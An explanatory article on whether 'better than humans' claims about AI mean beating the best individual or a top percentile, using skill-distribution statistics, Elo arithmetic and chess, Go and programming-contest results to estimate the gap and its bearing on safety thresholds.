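# Comparing AI with the best human or with the top percentile of humans

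## What "better than humans" can mean

People who build, test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a system's capability by comparing it with humans. A claim that an AI is "better than humans" can rest on either of two standards. Under a best-individual standard, the system must outperform the best living person at a task, such as the world chess champion. Under a percentile standard, it must outperform a stated share of a stated group, such as 99 percent of the adults who have the skill in question. A system can meet the percentile standard even if the best person still beats it easily.

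The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students, gives gold medals to about one contestant in twelve. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the language model Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 502 points on the 2025 problems, where a gold medal took 438.3. The model therefore did better than roughly nine in ten of a very select field. It apparently did not beat the winner, since Ginsburg knows of no AI that outscored the top contestant on any IOI problem set before 2026. In 2026, a version adapted to the contest scored 535.4 out of 600, more than the best student's 498.27. The gold threshold that year was 361.12, 137 points below the best student's score, so a contestant could win gold and still finish far behind the winner. Even the 2026 result does not fully meet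 the best-individual standard, because the strongest adult programmers cannot enter the IOI.

### Where the two standards come from

The best-individual standard goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than its own designers. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument would not work for a machine that only outperformed 99 percent of people, because the best machine designers might all be in the remaining 1 percent. Good also measured the machine's value against one exceptional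 person, the economist John Maynard Keynes. He took an estimate that Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a value of one "megakeynes" for the machine.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses the same standard. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Both definitions require a wide margin, whereas a system meets the plain best-individual standard by outperforming the best person by any margin. Bostrom excluded organisations such as companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not single intellects and do badly at many things a person does easily, such as holding a conversation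 in real time.

This leaves a gap in Good's argument, because machines are mostly the work of teams. Bostrom noted that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. A machine could outperform each of those engineers and still do worse than all 400 working together, although copies of the machine might form their own team.

When the comparison covers many tasks, "the best human" is also no longer one person. AI that would match people across most mental work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No human can do this. The best mathematician is not also the best negotiator, so a standard based on the best person at each task combines the abilities of many people. In the essay, "superintelligence" refers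 only to a still more capable system that outperforms human experts collectively.

The percentile standard has a more recent source in *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, usually called "Levels of AGI" after its subtitle. A system at the 90th percentile of a group outperforms 90 percent of its members. "Levels of AGI" sets out five levels of performance above a baseline of no AI.

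| Level | Required performance | Examples among narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa (voice assistants) |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (grammar checking), DALL-E 2 (images) |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
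| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) |

A narrow system needs to reach a given level only on its own task, while a general system needs to reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks or how many, proposed no test, and described the placement of examples as approximate.

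Levels 2 to 4 are percentile standards, while Level 5, "100 percent", is a best-individual standard. The word "superhuman" is most useful in this second sense, meaning performance above the best individual under stated conditions. The scale has no level between the 99th percentile and superhuman, though the gap can be enormous. If a million people have a skill, 10,000 of them may still be ahead of a system at the 99th percentile, while none are ahead of a superhuman system.

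*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a type of person. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts tests that psychologists use on people, divides them among ten abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. These scores are shares of the available marks, not percentiles, so they don't show how many people each model outperforms. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and none for storing new long-term memories.

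Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly ruled out "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people collectively know. Their bar therefore requires much less depth than Good's or Bostrom's, but it still requires a lot of breadth. For example, Stockfish would score close to zero on it, even though it plays chess better than any human.

### Four choices inside every comparison

Each of these definitions leaves some choices to whoever runs the test, including which people to compare the system with. The group from which a percentile or a "best" is taken is called the reference population, and changing it can greatly change the result. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays better than three in four radiologists, and better than practically everybody who never trained in radiology, is at the 75th percentile of radiologists. It is also above the 99th percentile of humanity,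 because fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist.

Morris and colleagues dealt with this by counting only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare a system with people who are literate and fluent in English. Three of them also worked on a later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits its purpose of profiling broad faculties such as attention and learning. For a specialised skill, though, the 99th percentile of such a sample could be far lower than the 99th percentile of practitioners.

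Some definitions do not specify a group of humans. *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes OpenAI's 2018 charter definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A reader cannot tell whether those humans are average workers, good ones or the best. The best-individual standard depends less on which group is chosen, since adding a million mediocre players to the group does not change who the champion is. But the group must still include the champion, and the IOI's does not.

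Researchers then choose whether to compare the AI with the human median, a high percentile such as the 99th, or the maximum. For any of these, they need a human baseline, the measured human score they compare with the AI's score. They get it from a large sample or from an expert panel, which is a small group of specialists. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the human sample. They called this a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but objected that "it is difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum value".

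Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If researchers test 100 people at random, the probability that the sample includes nobody from the top 1 percent of the population is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For the top one in a thousand, it is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. A system that beats everyone in the sample has therefore beaten the best of 100 people, who is probably much worse than the best person alive. The size of that gap depends on the spread of ability. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few people are further above the rest than a bell curve would predict, and researchers can learn almost nothing about how good those people are from a sample that misses them.

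Even specialists can easily blur the two standards. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary system. Their text puts it at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, but the caption to the same illustration puts it above the sample maximum.

Test conditions can matter as much as which people the AI is compared with. In Ginsburg's results, a smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems before specialised training and 291 after it. The score rose to 468 when Ginsburg added a procedure that generates, evaluates and refines many varied solutions. So the same trained model falls well short of a gold medal or clears the threshold, depending on how much computation it may use per problem. Repeated attempts can raise a score in this way whenever somebody can recognise a right answer. A system that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has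 a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, about 88 percent, of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The 2026 IOI run came close to this, since the AI worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Equal time does not mean equal effort, however, because a computer can pursue many candidate solutions in parallel. Burnell and colleagues would also test an AI system with whatever tools its makers have built into it, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Morris and colleagues thought the right comparison might depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they suggested, the informative comparison is a human driver who has modern driver-assistance technology,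 because that is what the car would replace.

Finally, evaluators have to decide what counts as winning. Good wrote that a chess program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with an opening trap from its memory, but that this would be "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which by his count gives 1,440 distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. Burnell and colleagues ask for unpublished test questions for a similar reason, since a system that has already seen the answers may score well without having the ability being tested.

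A real win can also prove less than it seems to. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, yet Morris and colleagues rated it at the 99th-percentile level rather than superhuman. They gave no reason, but one possible reason is that a short match is weak evidence about which side is stronger. The standard measure of chess strength lets us quantify how weak.

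That measure is the Elo rating, a number computed from a player's results that predicts how often one player will beat another. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised it. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the prediction is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With equal ratings d is zero and the expected score is one half. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games, which leaves 24 for the weaker one, easily enough for the weaker one to come out ahead now and then over a handful of games. Ratings from many games give a firmer answer, and they also show by how much an AI is ahead of the champion. They do so only if the AI and the champion have played within the same pool of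 opponents, because an Elo rating measures strength relative to that pool.

### From comparisons to safety rules

These distinctions matter in practice when a company or a government attaches consequences to them. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on release. The trigger is the test or judgement that decides whether a system has reached it. Morris and colleagues hoped that their levels would help with such decisions. They expected job displacement to become a concern once general systems reach the Expert level. They associated the most extreme risks with both the Exceptional level, which is a percentile standard, and the Superhuman level, which is the best-individual standard.

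Some thresholds are based on uplift rather than on how an AI ranks against people. Uplift is how much more a given person or team can do with the AI than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the AI with similar people who do not. An AI that any specialist would outperform can still give a beginner a great deal of uplift.

A rule that ranks an AI against people needs to specify which standard it uses, because the choice affects when safeguards are required. A threshold at the 99th percentile can require them while thousands of people are still more capable than the system, whereas a threshold set at the best individual can delay them until nobody is. If the rule says only "human-level" or "better than human", the developer and the regulator can disagree in good faith about whether it already applies.

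## How far the best person is from the top one percent, in skill and in time

The gap between the 99th percentile and the best person depends on the shape of the skill distribution and the size of the population. If a population grows from ten thousand people to a million and the distribution of skill stays the same, the 99th percentile does not change, but the best person is likely to be better because a larger group has more chances to include someone extraordinary.

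### The best of many people

On a bell curve, statisticians measure a person's distance from the average in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and only one in 100 lies more than 2.33 above it (the 99th percentile). A simple estimate for the best of 10,000 people is the level that one person in 10,000 exceeds, which is 3.72 standard deviations above the average. Across many such groups, the best member averages slightly higher, about 3.85, because some groups include somebody far better.

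If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people is about 1.5 standard deviations above the 99th percentile. On an IQ scale, where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, the 99th percentile would be 135 and the best of 10,000 about 158. The best of a million would be about 173, or 4.86 standard deviations above the average. Having a hundred times as many people raises the top score by only about one standard deviation, because high scores become rarer faster and faster towards the edge of a bell curve.

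A Pareto distribution, the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, falls away much more slowly. The share of people who score above a level x is

share above x = (m/x)^a

where m is the lowest score anybody gets and a is the exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 2, doubling the score cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. The 99th percentile is the score at which (m/x)^2 equals 1/100, so x is 10m. The level that one person in 10,000 exceeds is the score at which (m/x)^2 equals 1/10,000, so x is 100m. The best of 10,000 people therefore typically scores about ten times as much as a person at the 99th percentile.

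In a group of N people, the best typically scores (N/100)^(1/a) times the 99th percentile, where a is the exponent of the tail. That ratio is 100 for a million people with an exponent of 2, but only 4.6 for 10,000 people with an exponent of 3. Luck matters a great deal when the tail is heavy. With an exponent of 2, the best person in a group of 10,000 scores more than 12 times the 99th percentile half the time, and the average is nearly 18 times because a few groups contain an enormous outlier.

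An exponential distribution lies between the two. Each fixed step up the scale removes the same proportion of those remaining, so if 10 percent of people score above 20, 1 percent score above 40 and 0.1 percent above 60. The best of 10,000 people scores twice the 99th percentile, and the best of a million scores three times the 99th percentile.

| Shape of the distribution | 99th percentile | Level that one in 10,000 exceeds | Level that one in a million exceeds |
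|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (standard deviations above the average) | 2.33 | 3.72 | 4.75 |
| Exponential (multiples of the average) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (multiples of the lowest score) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

### Whether real performance has heavy tails

Psychologists who study work long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) tested this assumption on 198 samples with 633,263 people. Most of them (490,185) were researchers in 54 academic fields, scored by the number of articles they published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. The rest were entertainers, scored mostly by award nominations; politicians, scored by elections won or time in office; and athletes, scored by achievements such as goals and failures such as fielding errors.

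O'Boyle and Aguinis fitted both a bell curve and a Pareto distribution to each sample. The Pareto distribution was closer to the data in 186 of the 198 samples, or 94 percent. Eleven of the twelve exceptions were groups of politicians.

They also compared the number of people at the top with the number a bell curve predicts. Among 25,006 researchers in agriculture, a bell curve predicts about 35 with ten or more articles, which is more than three standard deviations above the average, but there were 460. Among 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy, the American music award, it predicts five with more than ten nominations, but there were 64. Among the 8,976 people who had served in the US House of Representatives, it predicts at most 13 with more than 13 terms, but there were 173.

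These counts are strong evidence against a bell curve, but they do not establish a Pareto distribution. In all three groups, between 1.8 and 2 percent of people are more than three standard deviations above the average. An exponential distribution puts 1.8 percent (e^−4) there, so it would have predicted all three counts closely. O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only the bell curve and the Pareto distribution, so their test could not have identified an exponential one.

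A later paper, *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017), fitted more kinds of distribution, seven in all, to 229 samples with about 625,000 people, including bank tellers, call-centre staff and grocery checkers. In 75 percent of the samples, the likely best fit was a distribution with an exponential tail. This category includes curves that look like a Pareto distribution for a while and then drop off faster. Aguinis worked on both papers, so this is partly a correction from one side of the debate.

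The correction affects the distance to the best person. With an exponential tail, the best of 10,000 is at about twice the 99th percentile, instead of the ten times given by the power law with an exponent of 2 used above. Joo and colleagues illustrate a pure power law (Pareto) with a sample of 1,000 in which the best person produced more than seven times as much as the second best. That tail is far heavier than an exponent of 2 gives. Such a distribution requires something like rare, huge jumps in output, while an exponential tail can arise just because some people steadily produce more than others.

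Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, raised the more basic objection that the measures themselves had produced the heavy tails. They argued that finding the shape of job performance requires measures that meet seven conditions. The measures should reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours, cover the full range of performers and of performance, apply to a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by people's motives. In data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, measures that missed one or more conditions often fitted a skewed curve better, while measures that came closer to meeting them fitted a bell curve.

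The condition about the full range of performers probably weakens the 2012 results most. The researcher samples include only people who had published at least one article in a top journal, and the Grammy sample includes only nominees. As Marritt explains in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, a sample from the upper end of a bell curve looks highly skewed even when the whole population is normally distributed. Suppose 10,000 people follow a bell curve and a researcher sees only the top 100. Half of those 100 lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the cutoff, while the best is about 1.5 standard deviations above it, so a chart of the 100 would show a cluster near the cutoff and a long, thin tail above it.

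Counting results adds more skew because nobody can publish fewer than zero articles, there is no upper limit, and people with longer careers or more resources get more chances. Marritt takes a baseball example from Colby Kennedy Nesbitt, another writer on performance at work. Home run totals are very uneven, but a measure that adjusts for how often a player batted is closer to a bell curve.

Supervisors' ratings avoid this problem, but companies often tell managers to spread them along a bell curve, so O'Boyle and Aguinis deliberately left them out. Marritt finds the reply by Beck and colleagues convincing but still warns against reading much into a bell curve of ratings. About half of the variation in a typical performance rating is random error. In Marritt's simulation of a company, that error hid most of the distortion that five years of hiring, dismissals and departures had produced in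 the workforce.

The gap also depends on the kind of job. *How much does performance differ between people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a large meta-analysis of less complex jobs, such as cook and mail carrier, in which the top 1 percent of workers account for 3 to 3.7 percent of total output. Their share would be 5.6 percent under an exponential distribution and 10 percent under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2. A cook at the 99th percentile is apparently not far behind the best cook, at least in the amount of work done.

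Both sides can be right if one is measuring ability and the other output. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and each extra standard deviation doubles what a person produces. Output is then strongly skewed. The best of 10,000 people is about 1.5 standard deviations above the 99th percentile in ability, and so produces nearly three times as much as someone at that percentile.

### One gap on several scales

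In chess, Magnus Carlsen's 2014 record rating is about 680 Elo points above the estimated 99th percentile. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,882 for Carlsen's record, the highest any human had reached. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) puts one standard deviation of chess skill at about 300 points. If ratings follow a bell curve with that spread and a mean of 1,500, the 99th percentile is 1,500 + 2.33 × 300, or about 2,200.

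This is a rough estimate. Grace got the 300 by dividing a range of about 2,000 points by seven, which assumes something like a bell curve. The percentile also depends on who counts as a chess player. Counting everybody who knows the rules would lower the 99th percentile and widen the gap to the champion.

Carlsen's peak rating, the highest on record, is 680 Elo points above the 99th-percentile player's, which is a third of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen. At his peak, he would score about 98 points in 100 games against that player. But if each of them played only beginners, then by the Elo formula the 99th-percentile player would score 99.97 percent of the points and Carlsen 99.999 percent, so those results alone would make the two look about equally good.

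Exams with a maximum mark can hide the gap between the best person and the top one percent. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had 666 contestants, and seven got full marks, according to *Наздогнав людей* ("It has caught up with people", 2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Seven out of 666 is just over 1 percent, so a contestant at the 99th percentile had the same score as the best contestant. Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had also scored 100 percent. Those models tied with the best contestants, and the exam had no harder problems that could show whether they were better. A year earlier, models from Google and OpenAI had reached the gold-medal standard but finished behind five students with full marks.

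Any statement about the size of a gap needs to include the scale. The scale matters less when estimating how long an AI will take to cross the gap, because the unit cancels out.

### From a skill gap to a delay

Suppose one safety rule takes effect when an AI reaches the 99th percentile and another when it passes the best person. The time between the two triggers is

delay in years = (skill of the best person − skill at the 99th percentile) / (AI's gain in skill per year)

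with both quantities on the same scale. A large gap can mean a short delay if progress is fast, and a small gap can mean a long one if progress is slow.

In chess, computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. AI Impacts dates the start of that period to 1957, when one program played at about the 800 level, and the end to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Computers gained about 43 points a year on average. At that rate, they would take about 16 years to gain the 680 points between the 99th percentile and the human record.

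The Fredkin Prize gives a partial check on that figure. Edward Fredkin established it in 1980, with separate awards for the first chess program to reach a master's rating, the first to play at grandmaster level and the first to defeat the world champion. Belle won the first award in 1983, Deep Thought reached grandmaster level in 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

In the United States a chess master's rating is 2,200, which is also the estimate above for the 99th percentile. A rule set at the 99th percentile would therefore have taken effect in about 1983. A rule set at the level of the best individual would have taken effect in 1997 if the match against Kasparov counted, or in 2006 if the rule required a higher rating. The delay would have been 14 or 23 years, and the estimate of 16 years lies between them.

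The chess dates are approximate. The figure of 800 for 1957 comes from a diagram whose source AI Impacts could not find, and another diagram shows a machine above 1,000 in around 1950. The 2006 date comes from comparing a Swedish list of computer ratings with the human list, and the two lists cover different pools of players. Even if the dates are off by a few years either way, the delay is still well over a decade.

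Chess computers kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best human. By July 2020 the top program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3,558, so computers had gained about 47 points a year since 2006, slightly more than before. The human record also rose, from Kasparov's 2,851 to Carlsen's 2,882. AI Impacts suspects that human players improved partly by learning from chess programs. That 31-point rise equals less than a year of computer progress, so it hardly affected the delay in chess. A rising human record could have a larger effect in a field where AI helps people more.

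Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took similarly long to cross the human range, more than 30 years. They were already better than beginners by 1987 but did not pass the best player until 2017. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Three games are too few to show who is stronger, so Grace used a second result. In October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke, the new version should have won more than half of its games against him. This assumes that strength against a program is a good guide to strength against a person, which seems reasonable here because the May version had just won its match.

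Both crossing times cover the whole range from beginner to champion, which is much wider than the gap between the 99th percentile and the champion. They also average over fast and slow periods. In January 2015 Grace wrote that Go programs were not yet superhuman but were getting close, and two years later one had beaten the top-ranked player. The delay between two triggers near the top depends on how fast AI improves in that stretch, so a thirty-year average is a poor guide to it.

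Grace's 2015 essay also offers some evidence on how hardware affects the speed of progress. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of computer hardware. If better hardware had been the only source of progress, closing the 680-point gap between the 99th percentile and the record would have taken 11 to 23 doublings. Human brains may gain much more from extra size. Grace used the modest correlation between brain size and intelligence to make a very rough estimate of 300 Elo points per doubling of brain size. An AI that improved at that rate would close the gap in just over two doublings.

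Grace did not regard this as a prediction. Grace mainly argued that AI usually takes a long time to cross the human range. It took about two decades in backgammon, and machine translation and self-driving cars had been improving gradually. The clear exceptions were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Grace concluded that general AI would probably also take some time to get from the level of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher, but listed faster scaling as one reason it might not.

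If the distribution of output has a heavy tail, the best person may produce many times as much as someone at the 99th percentile. An AI whose output grows by a constant amount each year would take far longer to go from the 99th percentile to ten times that level than it took to reach the 99th percentile. If its output instead doubles every year, closing a tenfold gap takes about 3.3 years, because 2^3.3 is about 10, and closing a hundredfold gap takes about 6.6. So even a very heavy tail does not guarantee a long delay when AI output grows exponentially.

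### Programming contests, 2022 to 2026

AI moved through the range of human skill much faster in competitive programming than in chess or Go. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54 percent of entrants, close to the median, in ten contests on the website Codeforces. Three years later AI ranked near the top in contests with much stronger entrants.

Some of the world's best competitive programmers compete in the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* describes the finals' two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. In the algorithm division, they must find exact and efficient solutions to mathematical problems.

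The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won the 2025 heuristic final, ahead of an OpenAI model in second place and 11 other people. Dębiak scored 1.81 trillion points and the model 1.65 trillion, a margin of about 9.5 percent, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*. The contest lasted ten hours, and Dębiak described himself as "barely alive" by the end.

The model beat 11 of the 12 human finalists. Since only leading programmers qualify for the final, it was almost certainly above the 99th percentile of people who enter such contests. It therefore met the percentile standard by a wide margin, but failed the best-individual standard because one person beat it.

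The Tokyo company Sakana AI later entered an agent in another AtCoder heuristic contest, a four-hour event with a larger field. The agent finished first, ahead of 804 people, with an algorithm that did better than the one the organisers had in mind. The field may not have included the best programmer in the world, so the win is weaker evidence about the best-individual standard than the number of entrants suggests.

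The result was clearer in the 2026 algorithm final, where an OpenAI system solved all five problems and finished ahead of every human finalist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The organisers had offered 600,000 yen to anyone who won the human contest and also beat the AI. OpenAI sponsored the event, but the human finalists were the strongest available.

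The IOI gives the most direct measure of the delay, because AI systems have attempted it in successive years. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its system would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants, at about the 98th percentile. In August 2026, the adapted Nemotron model that Ginsburg describes outscored every human contestant, in a field of nearly 400 according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The two systems came from different developers, but the best AI results went from the 98th percentile to above the top contestant in about a year.

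This probably took one year, rather than the 14 or 23 it took in chess, mainly because AI improved faster at programming. At its average pace, computer chess needed about 31 years to go from an average player's rating of 1,500 to Kasparov's 2,851. Programming AI went from the middle of the field to the top in about four years, roughly eight times as fast. Dividing the 16-year chess estimate by eight gives two years, which is not far from what happened at the IOI. The comparison is loose because Codeforces and the IOI have different entrants, and skill may be spread differently in programming than in chess.

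### A forecast for top performers

Each of these histories covers a single skill. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has tried to measure the human range across many technical tests at once. It started from a statistical method by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. The method, which is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, to rate the capability of AI models and the difficulty of the benchmarks on one scale. The Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models and calculated where each group would fall.

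| Group | Capability score | When leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet reached in the analysis |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, with a score of 2.81. The Policy Lab extended the trend of the leading models in a straight line and forecast that they would reach the top-performer level in October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

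On this scale, a top performer is as far above a domain expert as a domain expert is above an average human, 1.99 points in both cases. Models went from average human to domain expert in about two and a half years, or 0.8 points a year. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 2.81, and reaching the top performers' 4.53 by October 2027 requires almost the same speed. So the forecast applies the rule above, and its accuracy depends on whether 4.53 is the right score for top performers and whether the speed stays constant.

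The evidence for 4.53 is very thin. Most of the groups have only two to four scores, and the top performers have two. One is from a leading player on GeoBench, which tests people on working out where a picture was taken, and the other is from a three-time IMO gold medallist on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Both scored 90 percent. Two people on two tests cannot show where the best humans stand across science and technology. If the true level were half a point higher or lower, the date would move by seven or eight months, nearly the full width of the ten-month interval.

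The lower levels are uncertain too. On GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, one group of domain experts scored 81.2 percent and another 69.7 percent. The studies behind the human scores also differed in their time limits, payments and rules about tools. The ordering of the groups depends on which tests are included. The Policy Lab removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that are easy for people and used to be hard for models. With those included, average humans ranked above the domain experts, largely because researchers had tested average people on common-sense questions and experts on difficult science.

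The Policy Lab wrote that elite individual performance remained out of reach for now. That is no longer true in competitive programming. AI finished ahead of every finalist in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm division and outscored every contestant at the IOI in August 2026, fourteen months before the forecast date of October 2027. The forecast concerns an average over many tests, so these results don't refute it, and AI may pass the best people in other skills after that date. But a safety rule tied to the best individual in programming could not have relied on the forecast, even allowing for its interval, which began in May 2027.

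## Measuring against the world champion in games

Comparing AI with the best human is easiest in games, because a title or rating list identifies the best living player and the rules determine who wins. Most of the famous matches between AI systems and champions were too short to show which side was stronger, and some of the winning systems later lost to much weaker players.

### How a champion match works

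Organisers first have to choose an opponent. In 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion at Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. Fortune (2016) reported that experts had not expected a program to beat a professional for at least another decade. The strongest players were in East Asia, however. AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol of South Korea in March 2016 and won 4–1. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on AI and games, describes Lee as one of the strongest players, which falls slightly short of the best-individual standard. AlphaGo met that standard's requirement for an opponent a year later, when it played the top-ranked Ke Jie.

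Machines are sometimes tested against famous players who are not the current best. In August 2026, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Galbot played singles against the tennis player Zheng Jie in Beijing. According to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026), the robot returned forehands and backhands, fell flat on its back while chasing a high ball, and got up within seconds. Zheng is a former champion, so even a win over her would not have shown that the robot could beat today's best players.

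The organisers also set the rules and time limits, which can decide who wins. AlphaGo played Lee and Ke on even terms. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a freely available Go program, but with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a match report in a Chinese newspaper, valued this head start at about 17 points of territory. Shin also had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

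Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match from a Go teaching site, explains that the organisers chose conditions meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. The match therefore did not test whether Shin was better than KataGo, though news coverage such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treated the result as a surprising comeback for humans.

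The match is better understood as measuring how large a head start the best human needs. If the handicap and the time limits exactly cancelled KataGo's advantage, the probability of a 2–1 score to one side or the other would be 75 percent. The result therefore fits a gap of about two stones under those time limits, but three games are too few to rule out a noticeably larger or smaller gap.

*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, put Shin's chance of winning at 99 percent at the start of the last game. That estimate presumably assumes that both sides play at an engine's level, since Shin had already lost one game with the same head start.

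### How many games it takes

Suppose an AI is 50 Elo points stronger than the champion. The Elo formula gives it an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 0.571 per game. To show that the AI is stronger, a match has to distinguish 0.571 from 0.5, the expected score between equal players.

Luck makes the score in a match vary around the expected score. If no game is drawn and the players are about equal, the standard deviation of the score over n games is √(0.25/n). About 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected score, so the match is long enough when

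1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.071

which gives an n of about 190.

Even a match of 190 decisive games would fail to demonstrate a real 50-point lead about half the time. In those cases the AI would score below its expected 0.571, which is too close to 0.5 to be statistically significant. An 80 percent chance of demonstrating the lead requires about 380 decisive games. Larger leads require far fewer games, as these approximate figures show.

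| AI's lead in Elo points | Expected score | Decisive games needed if the AI scores exactly as expected | Decisive games needed for an 80 percent chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 190 | 380 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 15 | 30 |

A six-game match can rarely detect a small rating lead. If two players are equally strong, each has about an 11 percent chance of winning at least five of six decisive games, so a 5–1 win isn't enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the winner is stronger. A 6–0 win would be enough, but a player with a 50-point lead wins 6–0 only about 3.5 percent of the time.

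Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 was much narrower. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. If two players are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games. The match showed that a computer could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, but it was very weak evidence of which was stronger. AI Impacts also notes that the win does not imply that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. IBM retired the machine afterwards, so nobody could settle the question with more games. In the ratings AI Impacts used, the top machine did not pass the top human until 2006.

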